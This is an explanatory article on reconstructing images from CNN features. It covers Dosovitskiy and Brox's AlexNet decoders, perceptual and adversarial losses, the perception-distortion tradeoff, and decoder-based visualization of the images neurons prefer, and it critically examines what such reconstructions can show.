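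Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge that their advantage was expected, because the decoder is trained to minimize pixel error. The other two methods choose an image by matching its HOG features. Those features don't determine color or overall brightness, so an image can match them perfectly and still have a large pixel error. The decoder fills in likely values learned from its training data, which lowers its error whenever they are correct. Where it is unsure, it outputs an average, which also reduces squared error. The 24% figure therefore depends on the decoder's training as well as on HOG, and can't be taken as the amount of image information in HOG.

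Mahendran and Vedaldi found a feature-space error of 28% for their search and 66% for HOGgles. In pixel space, however, the two methods have about the same error, and neither does much better than the roughly 71% that a plain average image would get.

The less informative of two decoders can even have the lower pixel error. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of inverting DETR, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. One was a single decoder trained on pixels, as in 2015. The other was a chain of smaller decoders, each trained to recover the features of the stage before it. At a late stage of DETR, the chain's squared error was 46% higher. But the single decoder filled the gaps with structureless gray, while the chain's images showed recognizable objects, and their overall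 statistics were half as far from those of real photographs as the single decoder's were.

### Color and position in AlexNet's last layer

AlexNet learned its features from data, so their definition doesn't reveal what information they contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders reconstructed images very similar to the originals from the convolutional layers, with less fine detail at each successive layer. The error roughly doubled and the quality dropped noticeably between CONV5 and FC6. Reconstructions from FC7 and FC8 were blurry but still had the right colors, with large objects in roughly the right places.

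The decoder places an object roughly where it was in the original image, so AlexNet's logits must contain information about position. Without it, the decoder would have to place the object in the same average position whether it had been on the left or on the right. The images that Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produced from the deepest layers were sharper than the decoder's, but their colors and positions no longer matched the original, which had suggested that AlexNet discards this information.

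The search probably missed this because it covers all images, not just natural ones. In real photographs, moving an object changes the logits, but an artificial image can give almost the same logits with pieces of the object scattered across the frame. The smoothness penalty doesn't exclude such images. The decoder's prior does, which lets the decoder recover the object's position from the logits.

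### What training on labels costs

A small layer inevitably loses some detail, however it is trained. To find out how much of this loss is due to AlexNet's training on class labels, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the input. The architecture was the same as before, but training could now adjust AlexNet's weights too.

The autoencoder reproduced the input almost perfectly from CONV5. Its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurry, but much less so than those from the original AlexNet. Layer size cannot explain the difference, because the layers are the same size in both networks. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the difference as an estimate of the information AlexNet loses because it is trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

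The estimate is probably too high, because training both halves together also makes the encoder's information easier to decode. AlexNet was not trained for this, so its features may retain details that the decoder failed to extract.

A lower error at one layer than at another doesn't prove that the layer holds more information, because the error also depends on the decoding side. The autoencoder had a rather high error at CONV1 and its lowest error at CONV4, even though the network computes CONV4 from CONV1's output, so CONV4 can't contain details that CONV1 has lost. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that CONV1 loses a lot by moving its filters in steps of four pixels and then pooling, and that a deeper network can learn a better prior to make up for it. Without the four-pixel steps, the errors were much lower.

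Rathjens and colleagues ran a graded version of the comparison by fine-tuning DETR and ViT, a classifier that cuts the image into small square patches and processes them together, with four different weightings of reconstruction against the original task. Giving reconstruction more weight made the images sharper but made the networks worse at detection or classification. The reconstructions changed a great deal for DETR and much less for ViT, so the amount of image information a network discards for its task apparently depends on its design.

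### The recolored apple

The colors in the FC8 reconstructions could still be guesses, as they were with HOG. If the logits only indicated a lawn, the decoder would color it green anyway. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple and changed its hue to make a green and a blue version. They computed the FC8 features of all three images and passed them to the same decoder.

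AlexNet labeled the red apple a pomegranate with 93% confidence, the green one a Granny Smith apple with 99%, and the blue one a croquet ball with 96%. The decoder reproduced all three colors.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the features contain color. The three inputs differed only in hue, and the decoder and its prior were the same, so the difference between the outputs must have come through the logits. The blue version matters most because apples, according to Zhang and colleagues, are typically red, green or yellow and unlikely to be blue. A decoder that relied on typical apple colors would hardly have returned blue.

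Perhaps the decoder received a class name and returned a color typical of that class. Pomegranates are usually red, Granny Smith apples are green, and croquet balls come in bright colors. The color would still have come from the features, but only for objects whose color affects their label. The next experiment tested whether the other logits also contain color information.

Rathjens and colleagues extended the test from a single apple to many objects from COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They recolored the objects in six ways, for example by making them all blue or removing their color. In reconstructions from ViT, the new colors remained visible at every stage. In those from DETR, they were still visible after the first stage, a convolutional network, but then faded. By a late stage, a green stop sign had turned red again, a blue bus had turned red and a gray giraffe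 had turned yellow. At that stage the features no longer determined the color, and the reconstructions showed the colors such objects usually have.

The networks' own performance fits this result. When Rathjens and colleagues recolored whole images, ViT classified them less accurately, while DETR detected objects as well as before. This check involves no decoder, so the decoder's prior can't have caused the difference. It also shows that the recoloring test can come out negative, which makes the positive result for AlexNet more convincing.

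Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, changed the colors of reconstructed images by editing the features rather than the original photographs. They used SigLIP2, a network whose training includes matching images with captions, and a decoder trained with squared error. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, they calculated the rotation that best turned the feature vectors of the originals into those of the copies. They then applied this rotation to the features of new photographs. The decoder produced images with red and blue swapped, nearly identical to its reconstructions of photographs whose colors had been swapped directly. These features therefore contain color information in a form that a single rotation can change.

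Dosovitskiy and Brox warn that a decoder may give implausible results for altered features unlike any in its training data. The same caution applies to the remaining experiments on AlexNet, which all used features that no photograph had produced.

### The five largest logits

To test which logits matter for reconstruction, Dosovitskiy and Brox gave the decoder three versions of each FC8 vector: the complete vector, one with all but the five largest logits set to zero, and one with only those five set to zero. The reconstruction depended mostly on the other 995 logits and little on the top five, so the color of the apple does not come only from its most likely labels.

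A classifier's scores for the wrong classes contain a lot of information about an image, even when the probabilities are tiny. If a classifier gives "Granny Smith apple" a probability of 99%, the other 999 classes share the remaining 1%. Whether "tennis ball" gets one in a million or one in 100 million does not affect the label, but it makes a difference of 4.6 in the logit. Many such differences together can reflect the color, the shape and the background. Dosovitskiy and Brox connect this to "dark knowledge", a term for the information in the small probabilities that a classifier gives to classes it does not predict.

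The comparison is uneven, however, since one version lacks five numbers and the other lacks 995. A vector with 995 zeros is also very different from those the decoder was trained on, so a poor image doesn't prove that the top five logits contain little information. The good image from the other 995 is more informative, because the decoder could only have gotten the details of that photograph from those logits.

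Rathjens and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar input by training two decoders for the last stage of DETR. Both decoders received the position of each detected object, but one also received the scores of all classes, while the other received only the most likely class. The second decoder produced more generic objects, and next to a horse it produced a dark shape like a person, which did not appear in reconstructions from earlier stages. With less information, the decoder seems to have added what usually appears with a horse.

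Dosovitskiy and Brox also set a single FC8 logit to a positive value and all others to zero. The resulting images looked more like an average of all photographs in a class, such as "bell pepper", than like a typical member of it. For some classes, they were hard to interpret at all. This is roughly what a decoder can produce from a label alone, and it is much less than it recovers from the full set of logits.

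### Which features are active and how strongly

A feature vector shows which features are above zero and how large they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested these two kinds of information separately. In binarization, they replaced all nonzero values with a single constant, chosen to keep the vector's length the same. At FC8, where values can be negative, they also kept the signs. In dropout, they set a random half of the features to zero and rescaled the rest.

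Binarizing the features hardly changed the reconstructions from FC6 and had little effect on those from FC7. Nearly everything the decoder can recover from FC6 is therefore in the pattern of active features, which takes 4,096 bits, compared with about 131,000 for the exact values. The decoder was trained only on ordinary features, which would tend to make its reconstructions from binarized ones worse. The prior cannot explain the result, because it contains nothing about the particular photograph. The exact values may still hold finer details that this decoder could not show because its reconstructions are rather blurry.

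Dropout degraded the reconstructions more than binarization did, even at FC6 and FC7, where AlexNet was trained with dropout. This result is harder to interpret because the dropped features may have held information that no other feature repeats, or the decoder may reconstruct images poorly from vectors with half the usual number of active features.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also combined the two tests by removing half of the active features and binarizing the rest. At FC6 and FC7, removing a random half made the reconstructions substantially worse, but removing the weakest half made them only slightly worse. Both versions left the decoder with unusually few active features, so that alone can't explain the greater damage from random removal. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that a feature's size mainly indicates its importance.

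The autoencoders had the same architecture but were very sensitive to these changes, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern of active features. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the pattern to training on class labels with dropout.

### Images from random features

The last experiments show the decoder's prior most directly, because they use features that do not come from any photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox recorded how often each feature took each value across 4,096 images. They then drew a random value for each feature independently, keeping the usual share of features at zero. The first images had low contrast, so they doubled all the feature values.

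From random CONV5 features, the decoder produced images resembling abstract art. From random features of the fully connected layers, it produced images that looked much more like photographs, even though these features were independent of each other and real ones are not. A cruder method, which drew all features from the same bell-shaped distribution cut off at one end, gave very similar images. The exact statistics of the features therefore matter little, and most of the realism must come from the decoder.

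Interpolating between the features of two real images has a similar result. When Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with CONV5 features, the decoder overlaid one picture on the other, whereas with FC6 features one picture smoothly turned into the other. The intermediate images look plausible even though the interpolated features belong to no photograph, so a plausible reconstruction doesn't show that the features came from a real scene.

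Random features produced much less natural images with the autoencoders than with the decoders trained on AlexNet's features. An autoencoder's encoder preserves more of the image, so its decoder has less to fill in. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that reconstructing images from AlexNet's features requires a strong prior.

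## Adding perceptual and adversarial losses to the decoder

The squared-error decoder produces blurry images because it averages over details that the features don't determine. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox kept the up-convolutional design but changed the training objective to DeePSiM ("deep perceptual similarity metrics"). This objective compares the output with the original photograph mainly by their features in a trained network, and it rewards outputs that look like real photographs.

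The reconstructions became much sharper. They also became harder to interpret, because blur had been at least a weak sign that information was missing.

### Three networks and three losses

The generator G is the decoder, which turns features φ into an image G(φ). The comparator C is a network, usually AlexNet up to CONV5, that extracts features for comparing the output with the original. The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. D learns to detect the generator's images, while G learns to make images that D classifies as real. Together, G and D form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

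The generator minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img.

For training images xᵢ with features φᵢ, these are

L_feat = Σ ‖C(G(φᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖²,

L_adv = −Σ log D(G(φᵢ)),

L_img = Σ ‖G(φᵢ) − xᵢ‖².

Meanwhile, the discriminator minimizes

L_discr = −Σ [log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(G(φᵢ)))].

The generator's adversarial loss for a generated image is about 0.1 if D gives the image a 90% chance of being real, and 4.6 if D gives it a 1% chance.

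Dosovitskiy and Brox set the loss weights λ_feat to 0.01, λ_adv to 100 and λ_img to 0.000002. The adversarial loss doesn't dominate despite its large weight, because it is one number per image, while the other two sum thousands of feature or pixel values.

The feature loss also favors an average, but of features rather than pixels. By the same derivation as for the squared-error decoder, the best output is the image whose comparator features are closest to the mean over all the candidates. Suppose φ records fur but not the position of each hair. Averaging the pixels gives a smooth brown patch. CONV5 responds to fur in much the same way wherever the hairs lie, so averaging its features preserves a strong response. A smooth patch would not produce that response, so the decoder has to draw hairs, whose exact positions are hallucinated.

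The discriminator has five convolutional layers and then averages their output over the whole image. Each averaged value depends on a patch only 63 pixels wide of a 227-pixel-wide image, given the layer sizes in the *Supplementary material for "Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics"* (2016). The discriminator can therefore assess textures and small parts but hardly their arrangement. Dosovitskiy and Brox also used the three losses to train a model that generates new images from random numbers. Its images had realistic statistics but lacked global structure.

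### Leaving out one loss at a time

To find out what each loss contributes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders for FC6 with some of them removed:

| Losses used | Reconstructions from FC6 |
|---|---|
| Image | Blurry |
| Image and adversarial | Sharp, but with objects that were not in the photograph |
| Image and feature | Very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial | Close to the full version, with some artifacts, mostly at the border |
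| All three | Best |

They judged most of these results by eye, from a few example images.

A decoder trained with only image and adversarial losses can produce sharp but inaccurate images, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both losses. A brown blur could become a dog, a chair or a heap of leaves, and the discriminator would accept any of them if the texture were right. Adding the feature loss ties the sharp details to the original photograph.

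Without the adversarial loss, the decoder has the same problem as Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with a weak prior, because many unnatural images have nearly the same CONV5 features as a given photograph. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove more generally that if several methods reach the lowest possible average error, at least one of them produces images whose statistics differ from those of real images. Several methods can often tie for the lowest error when the error is a feature distance, so minimizing that distance can't guarantee natural images.

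The image loss matters least. Dosovitskiy and Brox included it because adversarial training is unstable and the extra term made the other settings easier to tune.

### Errors in pixels and in features

The table lists the normalized image-space error, then the feature-space error. The figures are the same in the first and published versions of the paper.

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
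| Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimization | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Squared-error decoder of 2015 | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| New decoder, image loss only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| DeePSiM, AlexNet comparator | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |
| DeePSiM, VideoNet comparator | – | 51 / 57 | – | – |

On both measures at FC6, DeePSiM falls between optimization and the decoder trained with only the image loss. The new decoder has more convolutional layers than the 2015 decoder. With squared error alone, it lowered the FC6 error from 51% to 46%. Some of the 2015 error therefore probably came from the decoder rather than from information missing from AlexNet's features.

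The most informative entry is the 79% feature error of the blurry reconstructions. They have the lowest pixel error of all, yet AlexNet computes very different features for them than for the original images. Even a fixed vector containing the average features of all test images would have a lower error, roughly 71%, by the same reasoning that gave 71% for an average image.

The expected pre-image need not be a pre-image itself. It would be one if Φ were linear, because the features of an average would then equal the average of the features, but ReLU makes Φ nonlinear. For example, a layer can use two opposite filters with ReLU to compute the single feature |x₁ − x₂| of a two-pixel image. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a feature value of 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a value of 0. Similarly, averaging many photographs whose edges lie in slightly different places removes the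 edges, and AlexNet's features depend heavily on edges and textures.

A high feature-space error therefore doesn't show that a squared-error decoder is badly trained. Even a perfect one could fail this test.

### The price of sharpness

DeePSiM's image-space error at FC6 is nine points higher than the blurry decoder's. Some increase is unavoidable. Blau and Michaeli prove that a method close to the best achievable results can make its images more realistic only by making them less accurate on average. This holds for any measure of accuracy, including distances between deep features.

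For squared error, the trade-off has an exact form, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives as

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})².

Here D* is the squared error of the average image, P* measures how far the statistics of such averages are from those of real photographs, and P is the deviation we are willing to accept. Because the difference between P* and P is squared, the first steps away from the blurry average add very little error, and the last steps toward full realism add the most.

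Blau and Michaeli also show that full realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. A sampler that draws from p(x|φ) has exactly twice the minimum, as in the apple example, so its distance is about 1.41 times the minimum distance. If 46% were the lowest possible error at FC6, such a sampler would have an error of about 65%. DeePSiM's 55% lies between the two, but its images are not necessarily as realistic as the sampler's.

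Blau and Michaeli point out that a weighted sum of an accuracy loss and an adversarial loss, like DeePSiM's, lets one choose a point along this trade-off. They trained networks to remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits. As they raised the weight of the adversarial loss, the outputs changed from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) derives a related result, that the uncertainty of a restored image rises as its realism improves. How sharp a reconstruction looks therefore depends partly on the weight the experimenter chose.

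### Repeated re-encoding

Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested whether reconstructions keep the features the decoder relies on. They reconstructed a photograph from its features, then reconstructed the resulting image from its own features, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. The pictures began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds with DeePSiM, but quickly drifted from the original with the decoder trained on the image loss alone, as expected from that decoder's feature-space error of 79%.

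The stability holds even though DeePSiM's first reconstruction from FC6 already has a feature-space error of 48%. The decoder must be turning two rather different feature vectors into nearly the same image, so much of the difference between them has little effect on its output. This fits the earlier finding that replacing the exact values in FC6 with a constant hardly changed the reconstructions.

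Re-encoding can reveal that a reconstruction contradicts the features, but not that the decoder guessed a plausible detail. In the apple example, the decoder that always returns red would return the same red apple every round, so a stable color may be either recorded in the features or invented by the decoder.

### Dogs from FC7 and FC8

DeePSiM's reconstructions from CONV5 were nearly perfect. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers preserved colors and the positions of large objects. For simple objects and landscapes, even the FC8 reconstructions were close to the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that even the predicted class probabilities contain rich information about texture, color and position.

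The evidence for texture is the weakest of the three. The 2015 study had already shown, with a recolored apple, that a change of color in the photograph reaches the decoder through the logits. But the discriminator rewards texture whether or not the features specify it. A comparable test would change only an object's texture and check whether the reconstruction changes with it.

In one example, the decoder generated images of dogs from FC7 and FC8. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so AlexNet has many outputs that distinguish dogs, and the decoder's training data included many dogs. A dog in a reconstruction could mean that the features clearly encoded a dog, or that they were ambiguous and the decoder produced a common kind of image. The reconstruction would look sharp in both cases, whereas a decoder trained with squared error would have produced a blur when the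 features were ambiguous. High logits for many dog breeds would suggest that the dog came from AlexNet's features, but even then the features might not determine its pose or coat markings.

One reviewer of Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper suspected that the adversarial prior makes the decoder reuse material from the training images. In the supplement, Dosovitskiy and Brox address the simplest version of this concern, that the decoder just returns a similar training photograph. They found the nearest training images to several test photographs, using pixels and then AlexNet's features. Most reconstructions captured the characteristic properties of the test photograph better than those neighbors did, especially for dogs. The decoder therefore does more than retrieve whole training images, but it could still combine fur, eyes and grass that it learned from many of them.

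### Other comparators

The comparator determines which differences from the original count as errors, so the feature loss can't teach the decoder to reproduce a property that the comparator ignores. In the first version of the paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox tried different comparators on autoencoders for small images. With Exemplar-CNN, a network trained to recognize image patches despite changes in color, the autoencoder lost the exact colors. With AlexNet, it kept the colors but damaged fine details such as flower petals and the sails of a ship. Dosovitskiy and Brox suspect that the four-pixel steps in AlexNet's first layer caused this damage.

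For inverting AlexNet, they compared four options for the feature loss: AlexNet's CONV5, its FC6, CONV5 with random weights, and VideoNet's CONV5. VideoNet has the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained without labels to give similar features to frames from the same video clip and different features to frames from different clips. AlexNet's CONV5 gave the best images, but the others also preserved the key features of the photograph. A reviewer noted that the single example with random weights might look much the same without a feature loss.

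A later study of human judgments supports using trained networks as comparators, whether or not they were trained with labels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people an image patch and two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. Distances between AlexNet features agreed with the human answers 68.9% of the time and pixel distances 63.2%, while people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Networks trained without labels did about as well as classifiers, but networks with random weights did hardly better than pixel distances.

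Another reviewer questioned the use of plain Euclidean distance between features. Multiplying a ReLU feature by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the classifier's output unchanged, but makes that feature's squared error in the feature loss 100 times as large. The same objection applies to feature-space error as a measure. Zhang and his coauthors avoided part of this problem by scaling the feature vector at each position to length 1 before comparing.

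### Is the feature-space score circular?

DeePSiM measures feature-space error with AlexNet, which is also its usual comparator during training. At CONV5, training minimizes nearly the same distance that the test measures, so the 37% error there largely reflects how well the training worked.

At FC6 the connection is less direct but still close. AlexNet computes FC6 from the CONV5 features c by multiplying them by a matrix W, adding a constant vector b and applying ReLU. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so for an image x and its reconstruction x̂,

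‖FC6(x̂) − FC6(x)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖c(x̂) − c(x)‖,

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch any vector. Pushing down the CONV5 distance in training therefore also pushes down an upper limit on the FC6 error. Feather and colleagues relied on the same property when they generated images to match one layer of a network, since an accurate match there carries over to every later layer.

The decoder uses CONV5 features only during training. At test time it receives only FC6 features, so it gets no extra information about the test photograph. But it may have learned to produce patterns that suit AlexNet in particular.

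The score is only partly circular, because about 70% of the improvement remained when AlexNet was replaced as the comparator by VideoNet, which has different weights and was trained without labels. The FC6 error measured in AlexNet was 79% with the image loss alone, 57% with the VideoNet comparator and 48% with the AlexNet comparator. Pixel error was slightly lower with VideoNet than with AlexNet, at 51% compared with 55%. However, VideoNet shares AlexNet's architecture, so it is not a fully independent check.

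Circular scores can be much more misleading than this. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) studied a common measure of realism that compares generated and real images in the features of an ImageNet classifier. Without changing any images, they selected 50,000 of 250,000 generated images to optimize the score. The score improved by 42% to 72% across five datasets, but the images did not look clearly better. The gain was 17% to 42% when measured with another ImageNet classifier, and only 4% to 11% with CLIP, which was trained using captions. They recommend confirming such results with a network not trained on ImageNet.

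The same check would suit feature inversion. One could compare the original and the reconstruction in a second, differently trained network not used to train the decoder. Feather and colleagues' results suggest that this would be informative, because when images were made to match one network, other networks' ability to recognize them predicted well whether people could.

Training a decoder on AlexNet features is fine if the only aim is an image with the right AlexNet features. But the feature-matching score is misleading when taken as independent evidence that the reconstruction resembles the photograph.

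### Why the decoder gives only one answer

A reviewer doubted that a decoder should return a single image and asked for varied images for the same features. Dosovitskiy and Brox agreed that this would be interesting, but they report that the obvious approach doesn't work, even if the discriminator also receives the features. In that approach, the generator receives random numbers z along with the features, so that each z can lead to a different image G(φ, z).

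One possible explanation for the decoder's lack of variety is that the training data contain only one image for each feature vector φ. A discriminator that receives the features never sees two real photographs with the same φ, so it has no direct example of how much such images should vary. No other term in the loss rewards variety. *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the same problem in other tasks where each input has only one example output.

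The image and feature losses even penalize variety. Lee, Ha and Kim (2019), in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, split the expected squared error of a random output into three parts. For a given φ, with m as the mean of the possible originals and m_G as the mean of the outputs,

E‖x − G(φ, z)‖² = Var(x) + ‖m_G − m‖² + Var(G).

The first two terms, the variance of the possible originals and the error of the mean, also apply to the squared-error decoder. The third, Var(G), is the variance of the outputs, so any variety in them adds to the loss.

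In the apple example, the adversarial loss rules out the brown average. Always producing red and sampling colors from the correct distribution both give realistic images, but the image loss favors always producing red because its squared error is lower.

Lee and colleagues observed this behavior when they trained a network to turn street maps of labeled regions into photographs. When they combined an adversarial loss with a pixel loss, the images looked good, but changing the random numbers had almost no effect on them. To remedy this, they generate several outputs for each input and compare only their mean, or their mean and variance, with the training data, so the individual outputs can differ.

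*Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* instead adds a direct reward for producing different outputs from different random numbers. This reward is risky for studying features because it also encourages changes to details that the features determine.

Ohayon and colleagues point out that an adversarial loss alone can produce a correct sampler if every output is guaranteed to have exactly the right features. DeePSiM is far from meeting that condition, with a feature-space error of 48% at FC6.

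## Using a decoder to find the images a neuron prefers

A decoder can also help find the kind of image that makes a particular neuron respond most strongly. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's output, such as the logit for "candle". The usual method, activation maximization, adjusts pixels as per-image optimization does, but to raise the neuron's value instead of to match features. Without a prior, both methods tend to produce unrecognizable patterns.

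Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used the DeePSiM decoder for FC6 to generate the image instead. They kept the decoder's weights fixed and searched for an input to the decoder that produces an image the neuron responds to. With no original photograph to compare the result with, it is even harder than in inversion to tell what the decoder added.

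### Gradient ascent on the code

The decoder G turns a code y of 4,096 numbers into an image G(y). In training, every code was the FC6 features of a real photograph. Now the search has to make one up. It looks for

ŷ = argmax_y [Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖],

where Φ_h is the value of neuron h in the network under study and λ is 0.005. The penalty keeps the code small. Nguyen and colleagues also clip each number in the code to between 0 and 3σ, where σ describes how much that feature varies across validation photographs. FC6 features are never negative after ReLU, and the upper limit keeps out values far larger than the decoder has seen. The clipping improved the images substantially.

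A run for the "candle" neuron goes like this:

1. The decoder draws an image from a random code.
2. The classifier computes the "candle" logit for this image.
3. Backpropagation calculates how each pixel affects the logit, then continues through the decoder to calculate how each number in the code affects it.
4. The code takes a small step in the direction that raises the logit, and the penalty and the clipping keep it in range.
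5. The decoder draws a new image from the changed code, and the cycle repeats.

The chain rule shows why searching over codes avoids static. Let g be the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix that describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. With step size η, one step of a search over pixels would change the image by ηg, while one step of the search over codes changes it by approximately ηJJᵀg. Multiplying by JJᵀ removes any change that the decoder can't produce by adjusting its code. The image can then change in at most 4,096 of its 154,587 independent directions, and the decoder learned those from photographs.

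Searching over FC6 codes produced whole objects, while searching over CONV3 and CONV5 codes produced repeated fragments, even though early layers give the best reconstructions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area of the image, so nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four. In a reconstruction, the original photograph determines this.

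They chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that produced the best-looking images. They could not have used a neuron's activation to choose the settings, because it had no correlation with how recognizable the neuron's image was.

### Does the decoder dictate the picture?

Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a lawn mower to explain the method's purpose. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a mower on grass, it could be responding to the mower or the grass. If an image generated for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But the decoder was also trained on photographs of mowers, so it may draw grass around a mower even if the neuron doesn't respond to grass.

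To find out how much the decoder itself shapes the images, they trained three new classifiers, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the normal ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one classifier, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The decoder was the same as before. It produced coherent, sharp objects in natural colors for the normal classes, but objects that were cut up, wrongly colored or washed out in their details for the altered classes.

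The decoder therefore doesn't force normal layout, color and sharpness on every image. However, the design made a positive result likely, because each classifier had to tell a normal brambling (a kind of finch) from an altered one, which favored neurons that respond to the alteration. The experiment doesn't show what the decoder draws when a neuron is insensitive to a property, as the features were to hue in the apple example.

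For many dog neurons, the decoder drew blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs, which could have been a weakness of the decoder. The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes an experiment on this question. The researchers took five classes, including "school bus" and "Irish terrier", and moved the photographs that showed a typical full view of the object into new classes. They then trained a classifier on all 1,005 classes. For the new classes, the decoder drew whole buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet.

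The decoder could therefore draw these objects, and the blobs reflected what the original neurons had learned. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terrier photographs in ImageNet showed such a view. For table lamps and bramblings, which the decoder usually drew whole, the shares were 31% and 49%.

The researchers also tracked neurons as a classifier trained. Early on, the image for the "swimming trunks" neuron showed people against a blue ocean. After about 300,000 steps, it showed the garment. The decoder stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier. The later image also suggests that the decoder doesn't add an ocean whenever it generates trunks.

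### Other networks and datasets

The decoder also worked for classifiers trained on other images. It produced clear scenes for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, which has 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of places. For a network that recognizes 101 human activities in video, the images were decent but less sharp. That network differs from AlexNet in both design and training data, and either could explain the lower sharpness.

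Nguyen and colleagues then kept the ImageNet data and changed only the classifier's design. The images got worse for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, although both classify more accurately than AlexNet. The decoder may suit AlexNet's features in particular, or the gradient may deteriorate through so many layers. Either way, a poor image is weak evidence about what ResNet has learned, and the method can't be used to compare different networks fairly.

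### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The search often reached nearly the same picture from different starting codes. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept returning a close-up of one plant against a green background, although real photographs of cardoons vary a great deal. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as sampling. For a class c, Bayes' rule gives p(y|c) ∝ p(y) p(c|y), and each step becomes

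y ← y + ε₁(R(y) − y) + ε₂ ∇ log p(c|G(y)) + noise of size ε₃.

The ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in the class, as before. The ε₁ term is a learned prior over codes. R maps an unusual code to a more typical one, so R(y) − y points toward codes that are more common among photographs. The noise is there to move the search from one kind of image to another.

The first attempt, training a separate seven-layer network as R, hardly improved the images. Re-encoding worked much better. The decoder generates an image from y, and R(y) is the FC6 features of that image. If the decoder can't generate an image that matches y, re-encoding replaces y with the features of an image it can generate.

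The new images varied much more, because of the prior rather than the noise. The best settings were 10⁻⁵ for ε₁, 1 for ε₂ and only 10⁻¹⁷ for ε₃, which sets the noise. With the same noise but no prior term, the search stayed stuck on one image. The noise is also too weak for the method to be a correct sampler, because the underlying theory sets the noise variance at twice the step size. So if a tenth of the images generated for a neuron show dogs, one can't conclude that a tenth of the photographs that excite it do.

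The variety is still useful. For a CONV5 neuron known to detect faces, the method produced human faces, dog faces and houses with windows like eye sockets, whereas a single image would have shown only one of these. But the generated images were less varied than photographs, with an average similarity of 0.23 between two images of the same class, compared with 0.10 for photographs. A separate classifier recognized 59.6% of the generated images, compared with 76.1% of the real ones.

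Nguyen and colleagues also varied ε₁, the strength of the prior, for the class "planetarium". When ε₁ was small, the search moved from one planetarium to another, but when it was large, the prior overrode the classifier and the images became generic. This effect is easy to notice because the planetarium disappears. It would be harder to notice if the prior left the planetarium in place and added a typical background.

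### The dispute over learned priors

Supporters of learned priors argue that weaker priors can't show whether a classifier has learned whole objects or only their parts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that handwritten priors such as total variation only make small patches look natural. With such priors, the image for "bell pepper" shows pieces of pepper scattered over the frame. The classifier may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole pepper and the search may have added more pieces because that was easier. With the decoder, the image shows a single pepper, and the experiment with cut-up photographs suggests that this wholeness doesn't come from the decoder alone.

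*Feature Visualization* criticizes learned priors for weakening the main advantage of generating images, which is that it can separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Looking through photographs that excite the neuron can't separate the two. Optimization can, because it rewards only what raises the activation. A learned prior also favors images in which things appear together as they do in photographs. The stronger the prior, the more the search resembles looking through the dataset, with the same risk of misleading correlations.

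The article recommends simpler measures, such as slightly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each step. Its examples show that these measures don't guarantee a correct interpretation either. The image for one neuron showed the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When the search had to produce several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur.

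In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues concede that a powerful prior may mislead, but they cite the tests with altered photographs. Those tests rebut the claim that the decoder makes everything look normal, but not the objection about correlations, so the grass under the mower remains unexplained.

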